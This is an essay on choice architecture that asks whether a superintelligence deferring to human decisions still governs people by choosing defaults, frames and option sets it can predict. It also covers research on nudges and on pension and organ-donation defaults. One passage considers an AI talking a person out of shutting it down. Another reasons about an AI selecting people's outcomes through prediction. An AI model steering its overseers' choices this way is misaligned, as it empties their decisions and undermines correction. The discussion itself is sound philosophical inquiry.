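# Can a Superintelligence Leave People Free If It Designs Their Choices?

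## Option sets, defaults and frames, and the argument about superintelligence

Choice architecture is the arrangement of the circumstances in which other people make decisions. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the idea in their book *Nudge*, which introduces it with a school cafeteria. The food has to be displayed in some order, and the order affects what pupils take, so whoever sets it has some influence over their choices. A similar problem arises for a superintelligence, an AI far better than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. Such an AI might never overrule anyone and still determine the circumstances in which everyone chooses, and it is not obvious that people would then be running their own lives.

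### The cafeteria

In the story, which Thrive Global's *The Cafeteria* reprints from the book, Carolyn directs food services for a city school system with hundreds of schools. She and her friend Adam, a consultant who has designed supermarket floor plans, plan an experiment that changes how the food is displayed but not what is on the menu. Some schools put the desserts first, some last, and some in a separate line. Some put French fries at eye level, and others carrot sticks. Carolyn finds that she can raise or lower the consumption of many items by as much as 25 percent. Thaler and Sunstein tell their readers that Carolyn is invented, so the figure is fictional too, and the effect of real displays and defaults has to be measured in actual experiments.

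Friends and colleagues offer Carolyn five suggestions for arranging the food: make the pupils best off, all things considered; choose the order at random; try to get the pupils to take what they would have chosen on their own; favour the suppliers who pay the largest bribes; or maximise profit. Carolyn is honest and dismisses the bribes. Maximising profit conflicts with her job in a school district if it leaves the children less healthy. A random order looks fair, but if each school draws its own, pupils at some schools will eat worse than pupils at others, and Carolyn could have prevented that. Thaler and Sunstein prefer the aim of making pupils best off, though they find it a little intrusive.

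Carolyn cannot always follow the modest suggestion to copy what pupils would choose on their own, even in principle, because her experiment has just shown that their choices depend on the order of the food. Some pupils may take the carrots wherever they are placed, and the suggestion makes sense for them. But a pupil who takes carrots in one layout and fries in another has no choice independent of the order for Carolyn to copy, and she still has to put the food somewhere.

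### Six terms

An *option set*, or menu, is the options a person can actually take in a choice. Travellers on a subway platform can choose between sweets only if someone has put a vending machine there. The philosopher Kalle Grill uses this example in *Expanding the Nudge* to distinguish designing choice content (which options exist) from designing choice context. Grill adds that a traveller on a platform without a machine need not feel thwarted, because the wish for sweets forms once the machine is there.

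A *default* is what happens if the person does nothing. Usually nothing changes, but designers can arrange otherwise. For example, a lawn mower with a dead man's switch stops when the user lets go, and a magazine subscription with automatic renewal continues at the subscriber's expense. The same set of options can have different defaults. Drivers in Washington State could once choose to add a five-dollar fee for state parks when they renewed their licence plates. The legislature, short of money, kept the same options but changed the rule so that drivers pay unless they ask not to.

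Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012) argue in *Choice Architecture*, the source of these cases, that every decision point needs a rule for what happens if the person does nothing. They qualify this for required choice, as when a software installer leaves every box unticked and will not continue until the user ticks one. But if the user does nothing, the software stays uninstalled. So required choice also has a default on the definition above, though few people would mistake it for a recommendation.

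A *frame* is the way the options are described, ordered and compared, with the options themselves unchanged. In a restaurant the chef decides what the kitchen will serve, and somebody else decides how the printed card presents it: whether hot and cold starters go together, whether pasta has its own heading, where the prices stand. (The word "menu" can mislead here. As a synonym for the option set it means the dishes and not the card.)

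A *choice environment* is everything about a situation that affects a choice, whether or not anyone arranged it. Rain, for example, affects whether people walk or take the bus. Sunstein wrote that "Nature itself nudges; so does the weather" in an abstract reproduced in The Living Library's *Nudging and Choice Architecture*.

*Choice architecture*, in the strict sense, is a choice environment that someone has arranged knowing how it will affect behaviour. An official who orders the names on a ballot, knowing that the order affects votes, is a choice architect. Thaler and Sunstein use the term more loosely, so that a parent describing schools to a teenager may be a choice architect without realising it, and Sunstein (2013), in *The Storrs Lectures*, applies it to the whole social background of people's choices. The stricter sense is useful because part of the dispute depends on whether anybody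 foresaw the effect. Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, describe opponents of nudging who see a moral difference between environments that someone modified to influence behaviour and unmodified ones. These opponents count an environment as unmodified even if someone designed it, as long as the designer wasn't thinking about influence.

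A *nudge* is choice architecture that steers people while leaving every option open and easy to take. A satellite navigation device nudges because it recommends a route without penalizing drivers who ignore it. Sunstein (2016), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, also counts reminders and warnings as nudges. He excludes taxes and fines because they put a significant material cost on one of the options. Carolyn nudges when she moves the carrots to eye level, but taking the fries out of the kitchen would not be a nudge because it would change the option set.

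### What deference would mean

The argument about superintelligence assumes that the AI is both very powerful and benevolent, so the worry is not that it will be hostile. One natural proposal for keeping people free alongside such an AI is that it should defer to them. Under *formal deference*, the AI may advise people and carry out their decisions, but it will not override those decisions. If a patient refuses an operation or a town votes against a dam, that decision stands, even where the AI can see that they will regret it.

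Defenders of nudging have already given a reason to think this could be enough. When critics objected that nudges threaten human agency, Sunstein replied that people who are nudged keep their freedom of choice, and that they would be exercising their agency within some choice architecture anyway. If pupils at Carolyn's counter are free to take the fries, then perhaps people who live among a superintelligence's arrangements are free in the same way, so long as it respects what they pick.

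One reason to doubt that the comparison carries over is scale. Carolyn controls only a lunch counter, and shops, parents and advertisers also influence the same pupils. In *Free to Optimize*, an essay on what kinds of help a very powerful AI could give without doing harm, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) observes that human helpers are unlikely to have exploited every connection between what a person does and what then happens, so something remains for the person to do. Even parents, the nearest thing in human experience to caretakers of much greater ability, cannot predict the future or steer a child in fine detail. A superintelligence might be able to do both, across far more of a person's life than lunch.

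The other reason is that a rule against overriding decisions covers only what happens after the decision. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, considers a person who wants to shut an AI down. ("Corrigibility" is an AI's readiness to accept correction of this kind.) The AI could disable the button, or it could talk the person out of wanting to press it. Disabling the button would break the rule, but persuasion would not, since the person would have decided to leave the AI running.

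A contributor to a forum discussion, *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, sets a related condition for following human decisions. A process does not follow people's decisions if it never considers how they would decide. It also fails to do so if a superintelligence helps so much that the result no longer belongs mainly to the people concerned. The contributor offers no measure of how much help is too much, which is the hard part.

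### The four premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Every choice has an option set, a default and a frame, and these affect what people choose.
2. A sufficiently powerful AI cannot avoid settling them, since leaving them alone also settles them.
3. If the AI reliably predicts the effects, then in settling them it selects the outcome.
4. Whoever selects outcomes governs, whatever they formally defer to.

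If all four premises hold, a superintelligence that predicts people well enough governs them even while it honours every decision they make. This argument is reconstructed from the literature on nudges, writing about superintelligence, and philosophy. No single author states all of it, and an author who supplies one premise may well reject the conclusion. Sunstein, for example, accepts that choice architecture is unavoidable but thinks that people keep their agency under it.

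Writers on nudges largely agree that every choice has an option set, a default and a frame. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Thaler and Sunstein (2003) hold that default rules, framing effects and starting points will inevitably influence choices, and they connect this to people's preferences often being ill-formed. Premise 1 goes a little further, from "often" to "every". It doesn't specify how large the influence is, which matters a great deal.

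The nudge literature also supplies half of premise 2. In *Libertarian Paternalism*, Thaler (2008) told people who wanted planners to leave choices alone that "It's impossible not to meddle." Sunstein extends this point to governments, arguing that even a laissez-faire state has to supply rules of property and contract, which fix who holds what before any bargaining starts. The other half concerns what inaction means for an agent that could have done almost anything. Some AI safety proposals use the *null action*, the policy of leaving the world as it is, as a baseline. On these proposals, an AI has altered people's values only if those values differ from what they would have been had it done nothing. Premise 2 treats the null action as one more arrangement, which the AI has picked by declining the others. There is dispute about exactly what is unavoidable and whether abstaining counts as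 choosing an arrangement.

Premise 3 depends on *reliable prediction*, a phrase Ivanković and Moles use in the debate over human choice architects. Here it means knowing well enough how people will choose under each available arrangement, including the untouched one. The forecast has to cover every arrangement for the AI to select what a person chooses. Let *A* be the set of arrangements open to the AI, and let *f*(*a*) be what a given person would choose under arrangement *a*. An AI that knows *f* across the whole of *A* also picks *f*(*a*) when it picks *a*, whereas an AI that knows only what the person will do under the arrangement it happens to set up has only forecast the choice.

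How much the AI has picked depends on *f*. For the pupil who takes carrots wherever they stand, *f* has the same value for every layout, so the AI has nothing to select. If *f* takes three different values, the AI can bring about any of those three choices but no others. The premise therefore has more force where people are easier to sway and where the AI has more arrangements to try, which is one reason its power matters as well as its foresight. If its predictions are imperfect, the AI selects the probabilities of different choices instead of a definite result.

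Existing software already does a crude version of this. In *The autonomous choice architect*, Mills and Sætra (2022) argue that any choice architect, human or machine, essentially selects, from a set of possible designs, the one predicted to serve a given objective best. Their example is Facebook's News Feed, which in the mid-2010s showed a user around 300 of about 1,500 posts a day, choosing those it predicted would interest the user most. Users could still visit any page they liked. Mills and Sætra draw no conclusion about superintelligence and insist that humans remain responsible for such systems.

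Of the argument's steps, the one from selecting to governing has the least settled origin. Sunstein comes close to it when he writes that choice architecture "effectively makes countless decisions for us, or at least affects our decisions", though the second half of that sentence is much weaker than the first. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that predicts how much money a person will earn and gives them in advance exactly enough to bring the total to the AI's target. One voice in the essay argues that the person still earned nearly all of the money. The other replies that the AI considered the alternatives before choosing the result, so the person was not steering. Yudkowsky sides with the wish "to really steer my own life, not just believe that I do".

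Premise 4 also depends on a philosophical distinction between the right to decide and *real authority*, which is effective control over what is decided, whoever holds that right. Philosophers who object to nudges have a related worry about what they call alien control, in which one person's conduct comes under the direction of another's will.

"Govern" and "free" are loose words, and three tests make them more definite in particular cases. Under the *selection test*, the AI is in control if it foresaw this outcome and picked it from several it could have brought about. Under the *dependence test*, the person is in control if the outcome would have been different had the person decided differently. Both tests can be met at once. When Carolyn puts carrots at eye level, foreseeing that a pupil will take them, and the pupil does, she has selected the outcome, but the pupil would have had fries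 by reaching for them instead. The *revision test* is whether people can inspect, contest and change the arrangement under which they choose. It takes up Sunstein's question about who will monitor the choice architects, which he raised about human officials.

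## What cannot be avoided, and whether doing nothing avoids it

Over the years, defenders of nudging have answered critics by claiming that influence, choice architecture, nudging or paternalism is inevitable. Some of these claims are false, and one is true but so modest that it is hardly worth disputing. Premise 1 of the argument about superintelligence requires only that modest claim. Premise 2 requires much more, because it concerns an agent that may want to stay out of people's choices and finds that it can't.

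### Four claims about inevitability

In 2003 Thaler and Sunstein concluded directly from the influence of default rules and framing that "a form of paternalism cannot be avoided". The philosopher Jamie Kelly notes in *Libertarian paternalism, utilitarianism, and justice* that they abandoned this conclusion in *Nudge* and wrote instead that nudges are inevitable. Sunstein has since preferred to say that choice architecture is inevitable. Ivanković and Moles complain that defenders of nudging use these terms almost interchangeably, and distinguishing them does resolve part of the dispute.

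The claim about paternalism is false. Thaler and Sunstein call a policy paternalistic if it tries to influence choices so that the choosers end up better off, and Carolyn doesn't have to try that. She could maximise profit instead. The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff made the same point about governments in 2012, arguing that a state does not act paternalistically when it designs things if it has decided that it should not use its designs to improve people's welfare.

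Kelly also rejects a more charitable reading, on which a planner with decent motives must be a paternalist once she has ruled out the indecent options. Suppose Carolyn has one prominent spot at the head of the line, and customers without settled preferences tend to take whatever is there. She can fill it with Californian greens and Chilean sea bass, which are better for their health, or with farm-fresh egg salad, which doesn't have to be shipped to Ohio. If the environmental gain outweighs the loss to her customers' health, a well-meaning utilitarian will choose the egg salad, and she won't be a paternalist. Kelly adds that the psychological evidence can't settle Carolyn's choice, since she can learn from it how each display affects customers, but not which effects to aim for. A benevolent superintelligence would likewise rule out the bribes, but it would still have to decide whose good to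 promote when one person's choice affects others.

Nudging can also be avoided, though this depends mostly on how it is defined. If a nudge has to leave every option easy to take, Carolyn can avoid nudging by moving the desserts so far away that fetching them becomes a nuisance. She would then influence the pupils more than before, which wouldn't satisfy people who dislike nudges. *From Libertarian Paternalism to Nudging—and Beyond* (Barton and Grüne-Yanoff, 2015) also defines a nudge as deliberate, and on that definition she can avoid nudging by not trying to steer anybody. Kelly accepts that nudges are inevitable, but only on the looser definition in *Nudge*, where any aspect of the choice architecture that predictably alters behaviour may count.

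The environment in which people choose inevitably influences them. Sunstein notes that television viewers are more likely to pick channel 2 or 3 than channel 150 or 200, although switching takes almost no effort. Default terms also make up much of people's dealings with employers, mortgage lenders and car rental firms, and people often leave them unchanged. Opponents of nudging accept all this, and Ivanković and Moles call the claim of inevitability trivially true.

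It is enough for premise 1, with one reservation. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff cite work by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer to support the view that designers can sometimes make a presentation neutral, and they suggest that governments might aim for this through education and better design. A doctor who says that 90 of every 100 patients survive an operation and 10 die has favoured neither description, though one of them still has to come first. So there is always a frame, but its effect may be tiny, or even zero for a patient who sees that the two descriptions are equivalent.

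The remaining claim is that choice architecture cannot be avoided. In Sunstein's loose sense of the term, this merely repeats the claim about influence. In the strict sense it seems false, because people arrange things all the time with no idea of the effect on behaviour. Critics chiefly object to something narrower still, design that aims to produce some behaviour, and this is often easy to avoid. In *Expanding the Nudge*, Grill imagines a city that decorates a park and chooses between the plans on cost and beauty alone. A Zen garden may inspire meditation and a large lawn may inspire sport. The designers may foresee this, but they do not treat it as a reason for or against either plan, and Grill expects sceptics about nudging to have no complaint.

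Grill also warns that once designers know behavioural research exists, they have to choose between using it and taking care not to. This warning matters more as knowledge grows. A government could order designers not to consider behavioural effects, but the order would be hard to enforce. For example, a park designer who thinks the neighbours are lonely can put benches close together, slightly facing each other, and say they look good that way.

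### The case against planned influence

Thaler and Sunstein reason that if people are always under some influence, it makes little sense to object to arranging it well. Hansen and Jespersen (2013) report in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* that Thaler and Sunstein regard their opponents' position as a "literal non-starter". The opponents answer that they object to one person planning another's choice, and never objected to influence as such.

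The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch made this case in a 2010 essay that Collins (2018) quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* They write that an employer who sets up a voluntary pension plan gives her employees a new option. If she studies the weaknesses in their decision-making and designs a scheme around them to raise contributions, her employees can still choose whatever they could before, but their savings now reflect her tactics as well as their own evaluation of the alternatives. Hausman and Welch conclude that she has diminished their autonomy without reducing their freedom. They even consider some gentle methods worse than open coercion. Drivers who buckle up because the law threatens a fine have at least decided to do so, whereas people who brush their teeth because of a subliminal message on television have lost some control over their decision.

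Hausman and Welch also concede that where nobody can avoid shaping a choice, shaping it must be permissible. They note that in Carolyn's cafeteria the position of the dishes would have swayed some pupils however she displayed the food. Yet they maintain that calculated shaping "imposes the will of one agent on another", even where an accident would have swayed people just as strongly. These claims are compatible if someone can permissibly shape a choice and still impose their will by doing so. The argument about superintelligence depends on the claim about imposition, because the worry is that people would live under a benevolent AI's will even if it did nothing wrong.

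Grüne-Yanoff takes a similar view of the state. Citizens will be influenced whatever their government does, but the government can choose not to nudge them and so avoid a morally suspect relationship with them. Writers such as Schmidt, in *Power to Nudge*, discuss this relationship as "alien control."

In 2005, the legal scholar Gregory Mitchell disputed the claim of inevitability, arguing that this kind of influence is inevitable only as long as people remain subject to irrational influences, and that they need not remain so. Experiments have found that asking people to give reasons for their choices can weaken the effect of gain and loss framing, in which the same outcome is presented as either a gain or a loss. If so, reflection can weaken both planned and unplanned influences, and the designer's influence seems less inevitable.

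Ordinary people seem less troubled by planning than these writers. Sunstein reports a survey by Hagman and colleagues of 952 people in Sweden and the United States. About 83 percent of the Swedes and 76 percent of the Americans accepted a company cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level and hides the sweets behind the counter. Fewer than half of the Americans accepted a rule that makes people organ donors unless they opt out, or a climate fee that an airline adds to the fare unless the passenger declines it. Sunstein guesses that they dislike designers who use people's inertia and inattention against them on morally sensitive or expensive matters. This suggests that the public objects to some plans, not to planning in general. But people can be content under someone's control, so their approval doesn't show whether someone is controlling the people in the healthy cafeteria.

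Pedersen (2022), in *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices*, starts from the same premise as the critics but draws the opposite conclusion. Choice architects will contribute to what people choose in any case, so Pedersen thinks they may consider which choices they are contributing to. On this view, they don't objectionably substitute their judgement for the chooser's, provided that the arrangement is legitimately theirs to control. For example, a cafeteria manager may consider how the layout of her own counter affects whether people choose carrots.

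### Carolyn, Naïve Bill and James

Ivanković and Moles try to show that the critics' distinction between planned and unplanned environments breaks down under certain conditions. In their version of the example, Carolyn manages a single cafeteria instead of heading food services, but keeps her expertise. She can predict the effects of every layout available to her, including leaving the counter as she found it. A customer who has read a magazine article about healthy-eating layouts recognises hers and complains that she is manipulating him. Carolyn replies that she had to pick a layout, and could not help having a fairly good idea of how each one would steer her customers.

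Naïve Bill has spent one week at Heuristics School and knows the effect of exactly one layout. If he runs a cafeteria and uses that layout, his customers do have a complaint, because he could have chosen other layouts whose effects he didn't know. In the notation used earlier, Carolyn knows *f* for every layout open to her and Bill for only one, so only Bill can set up a counter without selecting what people eat. It is a little odd that the person with more power over the customers gives them less reason to complain. Ivanković and Moles accept this result, and add that if some behavioural expertise behind the counter is hard to avoid, Carolyns are better than Bills.

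A third manager, Bridget, can predict the effects of several layouts but not all of them. Ivanković and Moles treat inevitability as a threshold and place her below it, since she can still choose a layout blind. They add, sensibly, that the more she learns, the more she gives up by choosing blind, because each layout she comes to understand is another good result she would have to forgo to avoid steering anyone.

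The customer then organises a protest, and the cafeteria sacks Carolyn. A skeleton staff who know nothing about how the layout affects choices happen to set up the counter in nearly the same way. Next, the cafeteria hires James, who knows as much as Carolyn did. He looks at the counter, sees what people will choose, and happily leaves it alone. The customer has as much reason to complain about James as he had about Carolyn. The only real difference is how the arrangement came about, and it is hard to see why that should matter to the customer.

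Ivanković and Moles distinguish two kinds of control. Anyone in charge of the cafeteria, whether Bill or Carolyn, controls the environment because they can move the food. Controlling the environment's effects also requires knowing what they will be. Bill has this control only when he uses the one layout whose effects he knows, while Carolyn and James have it whatever they do. They suggest that critics who worry about manipulation have this second kind in mind, and an expert in charge cannot give it up.

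The predictions only have to meet a fairly low threshold. At the least, Carolyn needs a good record of predicting which option a change will promote most and which it will hold back most. She can make occasional mistakes and doesn't need to put her forecasts in figures, but she does have to know her public. If she wants a community of meat eaters to try a vegan dish, she may do better to put it in the second most prominent place, because some of them would notice a dish in the most prominent place and resist it. Where the range of options is small, even a layperson may reach the threshold. A prison warden who has only two colours of paint, a soothing green and a rousing red, and sound evidence about the effects of both, will be choosing how aggressive the inmates are whichever colour is used.

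The conclusion is narrower than the one Thaler and Sunstein wanted. It implies only that Carolyn can't defend a layout on the grounds that she left it alone, so she has to compare layouts by what they promote. It doesn't imply that she should make people healthier. Ivanković and Moles observe that whether a deliberate design pushes people harder than an accidental one varies from case to case. A customer who wants a balanced diet but keeps giving in to the desserts on a badly arranged counter is already under a strong influence, and a redesign may well weaken it.

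Grill reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Grill holds that no choice context in an artificial environment is morally neutral, so leaving one unchanged requires justification just as changing it does, at least when the change would require no sacrifice. Grill allows that untouched wilderness may be special, since it contains nobody's attempt to influence us, and that the same might hold for a foreign town built for other people that has not yet adjusted to tourists. These exceptions would be harder to defend if a superintelligence existed. If it had known about the town for years and could have changed any street in it, the town would still show no trace of its designs, but the AI would be in the same position towards the town as James is towards the counter.

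### Acts and omissions, intending and foreseeing

Many people think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and that intending harm is worse than foreseeing it as a side effect. Anyone who holds these views has a reason to prefer James to Carolyn, or a designer who cares only about beauty to one who aims to influence behaviour.

Ivanković and Moles remain agnostic about the general difference between acts and omissions. They claim only that it becomes negligible where one person can predict, cause and prevent the effects of every arrangement. Their example is food with added iron, which would benefit most customers but could seriously harm those with haemochromatosis, a rare condition in which iron builds up and damages vital organs. A manager who displays this food prominently has to answer for the foreseeable harm, even though she doesn't want it. They argue that she would therefore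 also have to answer for it if she had found the display in place and left it there.

This seems right about the iron, but it is less clear that it holds for everything on the counter. The manager has to answer for the display she inherited because customers will get hurt and she could easily prevent it. If the display only affects whether people eat more carrots or more peas, it isn't obvious that she has anything to answer for, however well she foresees the result.

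Ivanković and Moles conclude that intention matters less for whether an arrangement is permissible when the designer can reliably foresee its effects, though they leave open how much less. They cite experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, who found that people often treat a harm that somebody merely foresaw as if that person had intended it. They also cite the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, who has written that once behavioural science reveals how a setting affects choice, "intentionality is forced, in a sense", because the designer can no longer claim ignorance and still has to decide on something.

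Knobe's finding gives little help in the case of a benevolent AI. As they acknowledge in a footnote, his subjects usually did not regard a good side effect as intended, even when someone had foreseen it. Most of what a benevolent superintelligence foresees about people's choices would presumably be good, or at least harmless, so ordinary judgement would tend not to count it as intended. The findings also record how people talk about intention, and people may talk about it in ways that serve to assign blame.

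Blumenthal-Barby's remark also has a gap. Someone who knows that every road home passes a bakery will knowingly pass one, but may have picked the road for its trees. Likewise, a designer who foresees the effects of every arrangement has to accept some effect, but she doesn't have to choose an arrangement for the sake of its effect, and Grill's park planners didn't. Grill thinks this makes no moral difference, because aiming to influence behaviour is often innocent, as when someone picks the more alarming of two warning signs for a power station. That is a good reply to people who think steering is always wrong, but it doesn't address who is in charge, which can depend on what the designer was aiming at even when every aim involved is decent.

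### Jeff and the posters

Mitchell objected that people can escape the influence by thinking about it. Ivanković and Moles answer with a story about Jeff, a student in his last year of high school. Carolyn puts up posters about how a cafeteria can influence food choices, and tells her staff to ask students for their reasons. Jeff reads the posters for several days and takes the advice. Then he gets busy with exams and his social life and stops noticing the posters, and the layout again influences what he eats.

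One might say that Jeff has let this happen, since he had the means to resist and stopped using them. They reply that he can't use them everywhere. If every shop, office and website prompts him to reflect, he won't have enough attention to respond to them all. Reflection lets him choose which influences to escape, but the others still affect him.

The story supports less than it might seem to. Jeff's attention is limited, but he can give it to the choices that matter to him and not think much about lunch, and many people would call that running one's own life quite well. So when the choice architects are human, Mitchell still has a point despite the reply. Jeff can't avoid their influence everywhere in his day, but he can avoid it in any particular place he cares enough about.

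An AI that predicts Jeff well would change this. It would predict which posters he will read, for how many days, and what he will decide after thinking about it. Whether to put up posters would then be one more feature of the arrangement, with its own value of *f*. His reflection would still be his, and it might be excellent, but the AI would now foresee it when choosing.

### When the forecast covers everybody

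Ivanković and Moles limit their claim to settings where evidence is easy to get, the available arrangements are few and the effects are stable. Defaults and cafeterias fit this description best, and some conversations between doctors and patients may fit it too. The predictions also apply only to groups. Carolyn can't predict what the disgruntled customer will have for lunch without knowing his tastes and values intimately. Similarly, casino designers can arrange things so that most gamblers end up poorer over many plays, without knowing whether a given gambler will pull the lever.

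Both limits leave people some freedom. Carolyn plans for the crowd, not for any one customer, and each customer leaves her cafeteria after half an hour and goes somewhere that nobody has studied.

Carolyn knows only group totals, roughly how many people will choose each dish. A superintelligence might know *f*ᵢ(*a*), what each person *i* would choose under each arrangement *a*. This would do more than make its predictions more accurate. Suppose 60 of 100 pupils would take carrots under either of two layouts, but not the same 60. Carolyn would consider the layouts equivalent and might as well choose the prettier one. An AI that knows each pupil would see that the layout decides who eats the carrots, so its extra knowledge alone gives it a choice that Carolyn didn't have.

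Individual prediction also multiplies the arrangements, because each person can have a separate set instead of sharing one with the crowd. One counter has to serve everyone, but a default can differ from person to person. Sunstein considered this in 2013, before anyone could do it well. His examples were different savings plans for a thirty-year-old and a sixty-year-old and, eventually, default rules for health insurance, privacy settings or car rental based on each person's past choices. He saw personalized defaults as a way to avoid steering people with different needs in one direction, and they would do that.

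If we take away the limit to certain settings as well, the condition that Ivanković and Moles lay down for a few counters and clinics holds almost everywhere. They do not draw this conclusion. Their paper mentions AI only in a footnote, where they remark that it might one day eliminate the role of choice architects and that the prospect still seems distant. Perhaps it might, for human architects. But an AI that took over the arranging would hold the role itself, with better forecasts than anyone who held it before. The way out that they concede in the human case, which is to keep experts away from such jobs, would have to take the form of keeping the AI out of them. (Randomising the arrangement is another, and so is an AI that declines to make the forecast.)

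Keeping the AI out raises a difficulty for premise 2. Carolyn and James both have the job of arranging the cafeteria counter. Suppose a retired psychologist who knows as much as they do eats there every day and could easily slip in before opening time to move the carrots. She foresees what people will choose and could change it, but doesn't. Hardly anyone would say that she settles what the other customers eat, because the counter is not hers to arrange. This is close to what Pedersen means by a legitimate sphere of control. Grill similarly writes that an agent with a general right to shape some environment may do so with behaviour in mind, and that it becomes a problem when the aim lies outside the agent's legitimate concerns.

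So it matters whether people have put the superintelligence in charge or whether it could merely take charge. An AI to which a city has handed its schools, hospitals and websites is in James's position. Premise 2 looks sound for such an AI, because it must either leave the city's arrangements as they are or change them, and it knows what would result from each. An AI that could rearrange the city but has not been given that role resembles the psychologist. The comparison is imperfect because the manager could lock the door against her, and nobody may be able to lock out a superintelligence. But if ability alone made the AI the one who decides everything, then the psychologist would be deciding how lunch is laid out whenever the manager forgot to lock the door, even if she never went in.

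### Unlimited power and the null action

A thought experiment from the debate about AI takeover presents an extreme version of the case. A person receives unlimited power that works with perfect precision and has no side effects. How could this person use it without taking over the world?

A person with unlimited power who does nothing still leaves the sick to be sick and the dying to die. The reasoning is that of the old puzzle about evil attributed to Epicurus, in which a god who wants to prevent evil but can't is not all-powerful, and one who can but doesn't want to is malevolent. The computer scientist Peter Norvig once compared refusing to act to refusing to let time pass. Someone with such power also can't plead that helping was too difficult or would have meant hurting someone else. Leaving the decision to others doesn't solve the problem either, unless the person can explain how that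 differs from doing nothing.

This is the most extreme form of premise 2, and people who repeat the argument tend to leave out a qualification. Someone who abstains for fear of destroying the world has done the right thing if the fear is justified. Murderers are still responsible for their murders afterwards, and people who help others still deserve the credit. Saying that someone who does nothing to the world has taken it over also stretches the ordinary meaning of the words.

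The reasoning from Epicurus concerns responsibility, and being responsible for what happens to people is different from ruling them. A lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown is to blame for the death, perhaps as much as anyone could be, but never ruled the swimmer. A monarch is not to blame for misfortunes that no one could have foreseen or prevented, but still rules the people who suffer them. So even if the null action makes a superintelligence answerable for everything it could have prevented, it doesn't follow that it has been governing everyone. Ivanković and Moles mostly write about what Carolyn must answer for, and their strongest case, the iron, is about that too.

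But they also say that she controls the effects, and control is closer to ruling. The reason an agent leaves things alone matters here. James may have left the counter alone because he liked what he saw. He might have moved the carrots if he had foreseen that everyone would choose fries. If so, what the customers eat is subject to his approval, although he never touched a dish. Another manager might refuse on principle to rearrange the food to influence people, and would have left the fries where they were. He knows as much as James, but that knowledge doesn't affect what he does. If *a*₀ is the untouched arrangement, James chooses *a*₀ because of *f*(*a*₀), while the other manager chooses it whatever *f*(*a*₀) is.

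One can object that when a superintelligence adopts a principle of never interfering, it foresees the whole history that will follow and could have had a different one. This objection succeeds if the AI adopted the principle because it liked that history. But if it adopted the principle because it doubted its own judgement, or because it thought that people's lives were not its to arrange, the forecast played no part in its decision, and it seems too strong to say that it "selected" the outcome. Ivanković and Moles might reply that it is still accountable, but one can grant this without conceding that it governs.

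An AI that abstained on principle would have to do so even during epidemics and famines that it could end in an afternoon, which would make it useless to everyone. A benevolent superintelligence would surely make exceptions. Once it does, it has to judge its forecasts by some standard, and it leaves an arrangement alone only if the arrangement meets that standard. Ivanković and Moles make a similar objection to people who would remove the dangerous layouts and choose among the rest at random. They ask why people who have already intervened that far would keep the layouts that benefit nobody.

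An AI can set a low standard for what it leaves alone and keep it low, just as a health inspector can close kitchens that poison people without starting to plan the city's dinners. How far an AI that sometimes does nothing is still choosing for people depends on how bad a forecast has to be before it steps in. If it intervenes whenever someone could do slightly better, it has picked every arrangement it leaves alone as the best available. If it intervenes only against catastrophes, its approval of a person's choice means only that it doesn't expect a catastrophe.

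## How strongly defaults and presentation move human choices

Premise 1 leaves open how much the arrangement of options changes people's choices (how much *f* varies). Economists and psychologists have been measuring this effect for more than two decades, mostly in cases where humans design choices for large groups, and they disagree sharply about the results. More recently, several teams have run experiments in which an AI system presents the options.

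### Pension defaults, at first and later

The best-known evidence comes from retirement saving. In a 401(k) plan, a common workplace pension in the United States, employees save a share of each paycheck and the employer often contributes too. Employees once had to sign up, but under automatic enrolment the firm enrols them and they can opt out. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied a large company that made this change while keeping employees' options the same. Fifteen months later, participation was 48 percentage points higher among newly hired employees and 11 points higher across the whole workforce, according to a summary by Choi, Laibson and colleagues.

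People can join a savings plan without ending up with much more money. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic escalation (a regular rise in the contribution unless the employee declines it) or both between 2005 and 2011. The new rules covered only people hired after a certain date, so the economists could compare 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. For each employee, they calculated the constant savings rate that would have produced the same net savings by the end of the job. When they extrapolated from the first year of employment and assumed that 85 percent of people accept escalation, much as a reader of the early papers would have done, the defaults seemed to raise saving by 2.6 percentage points of income. Their fullest accounting put the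 increase at 0.6 points.

Part of the gap closed because employees who had to sign up themselves eventually did, and then raised their contributions faster than those the firm had enrolled. Escalation was also less popular than it had looked. In a larger sample of 21 firms, 43 percent of employees accepted the first increase and 29 percent the third. Many workers left before they had earned the right to keep all of the employer's contributions, and departing workers cashed out 42 percent of the balances. Nine firms is a small sample, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge, though records from much larger groups of savers show similar losses.

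The default strongly affected who was in the plan but only slightly affected how much they had saved when they left. Many people evidently went on choosing for themselves, but the firm had arranged only one or two forms. People lost savings on other occasions, especially when they changed jobs, and those occasions had their own arrangements. Choi and colleagues suggest making old savings harder to withdraw and carrying a person's contribution rate over to the next employer. An architect who arranged all of these occasions together could presumably keep more of the 2.6 points.

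### Consent to organ donation, and donations

In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked people online to imagine that they had moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. The sample was small, at 161 people according to Coglode's *We tend to accept the option pre-chosen for us*. One group had to opt in to become donors, a second were donors unless they opted out, and a third had to choose with no default. According to *In the Literature* (2005), 42, 82 and 79 percent respectively agreed to donate. Changing the answer took one click, so effort can hardly explain the difference. Consent was about as high without a default as under the opt-out rule, and much lower under the opt-in rule, which was the usual practice in the United States at the time.

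These were answers to a hypothetical question. The same paper also compares European countries, where the gap looks even larger, with consent rates above 90 percent under opt-out rules and far lower under opt-in rules. Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, complains that even eminent readers have misunderstood this comparison. The figure for an opt-out country counts everyone who hasn't objected, including people who have never thought about it. It measures presumed consent, which doesn't by itself give hospitals organs to transplant.

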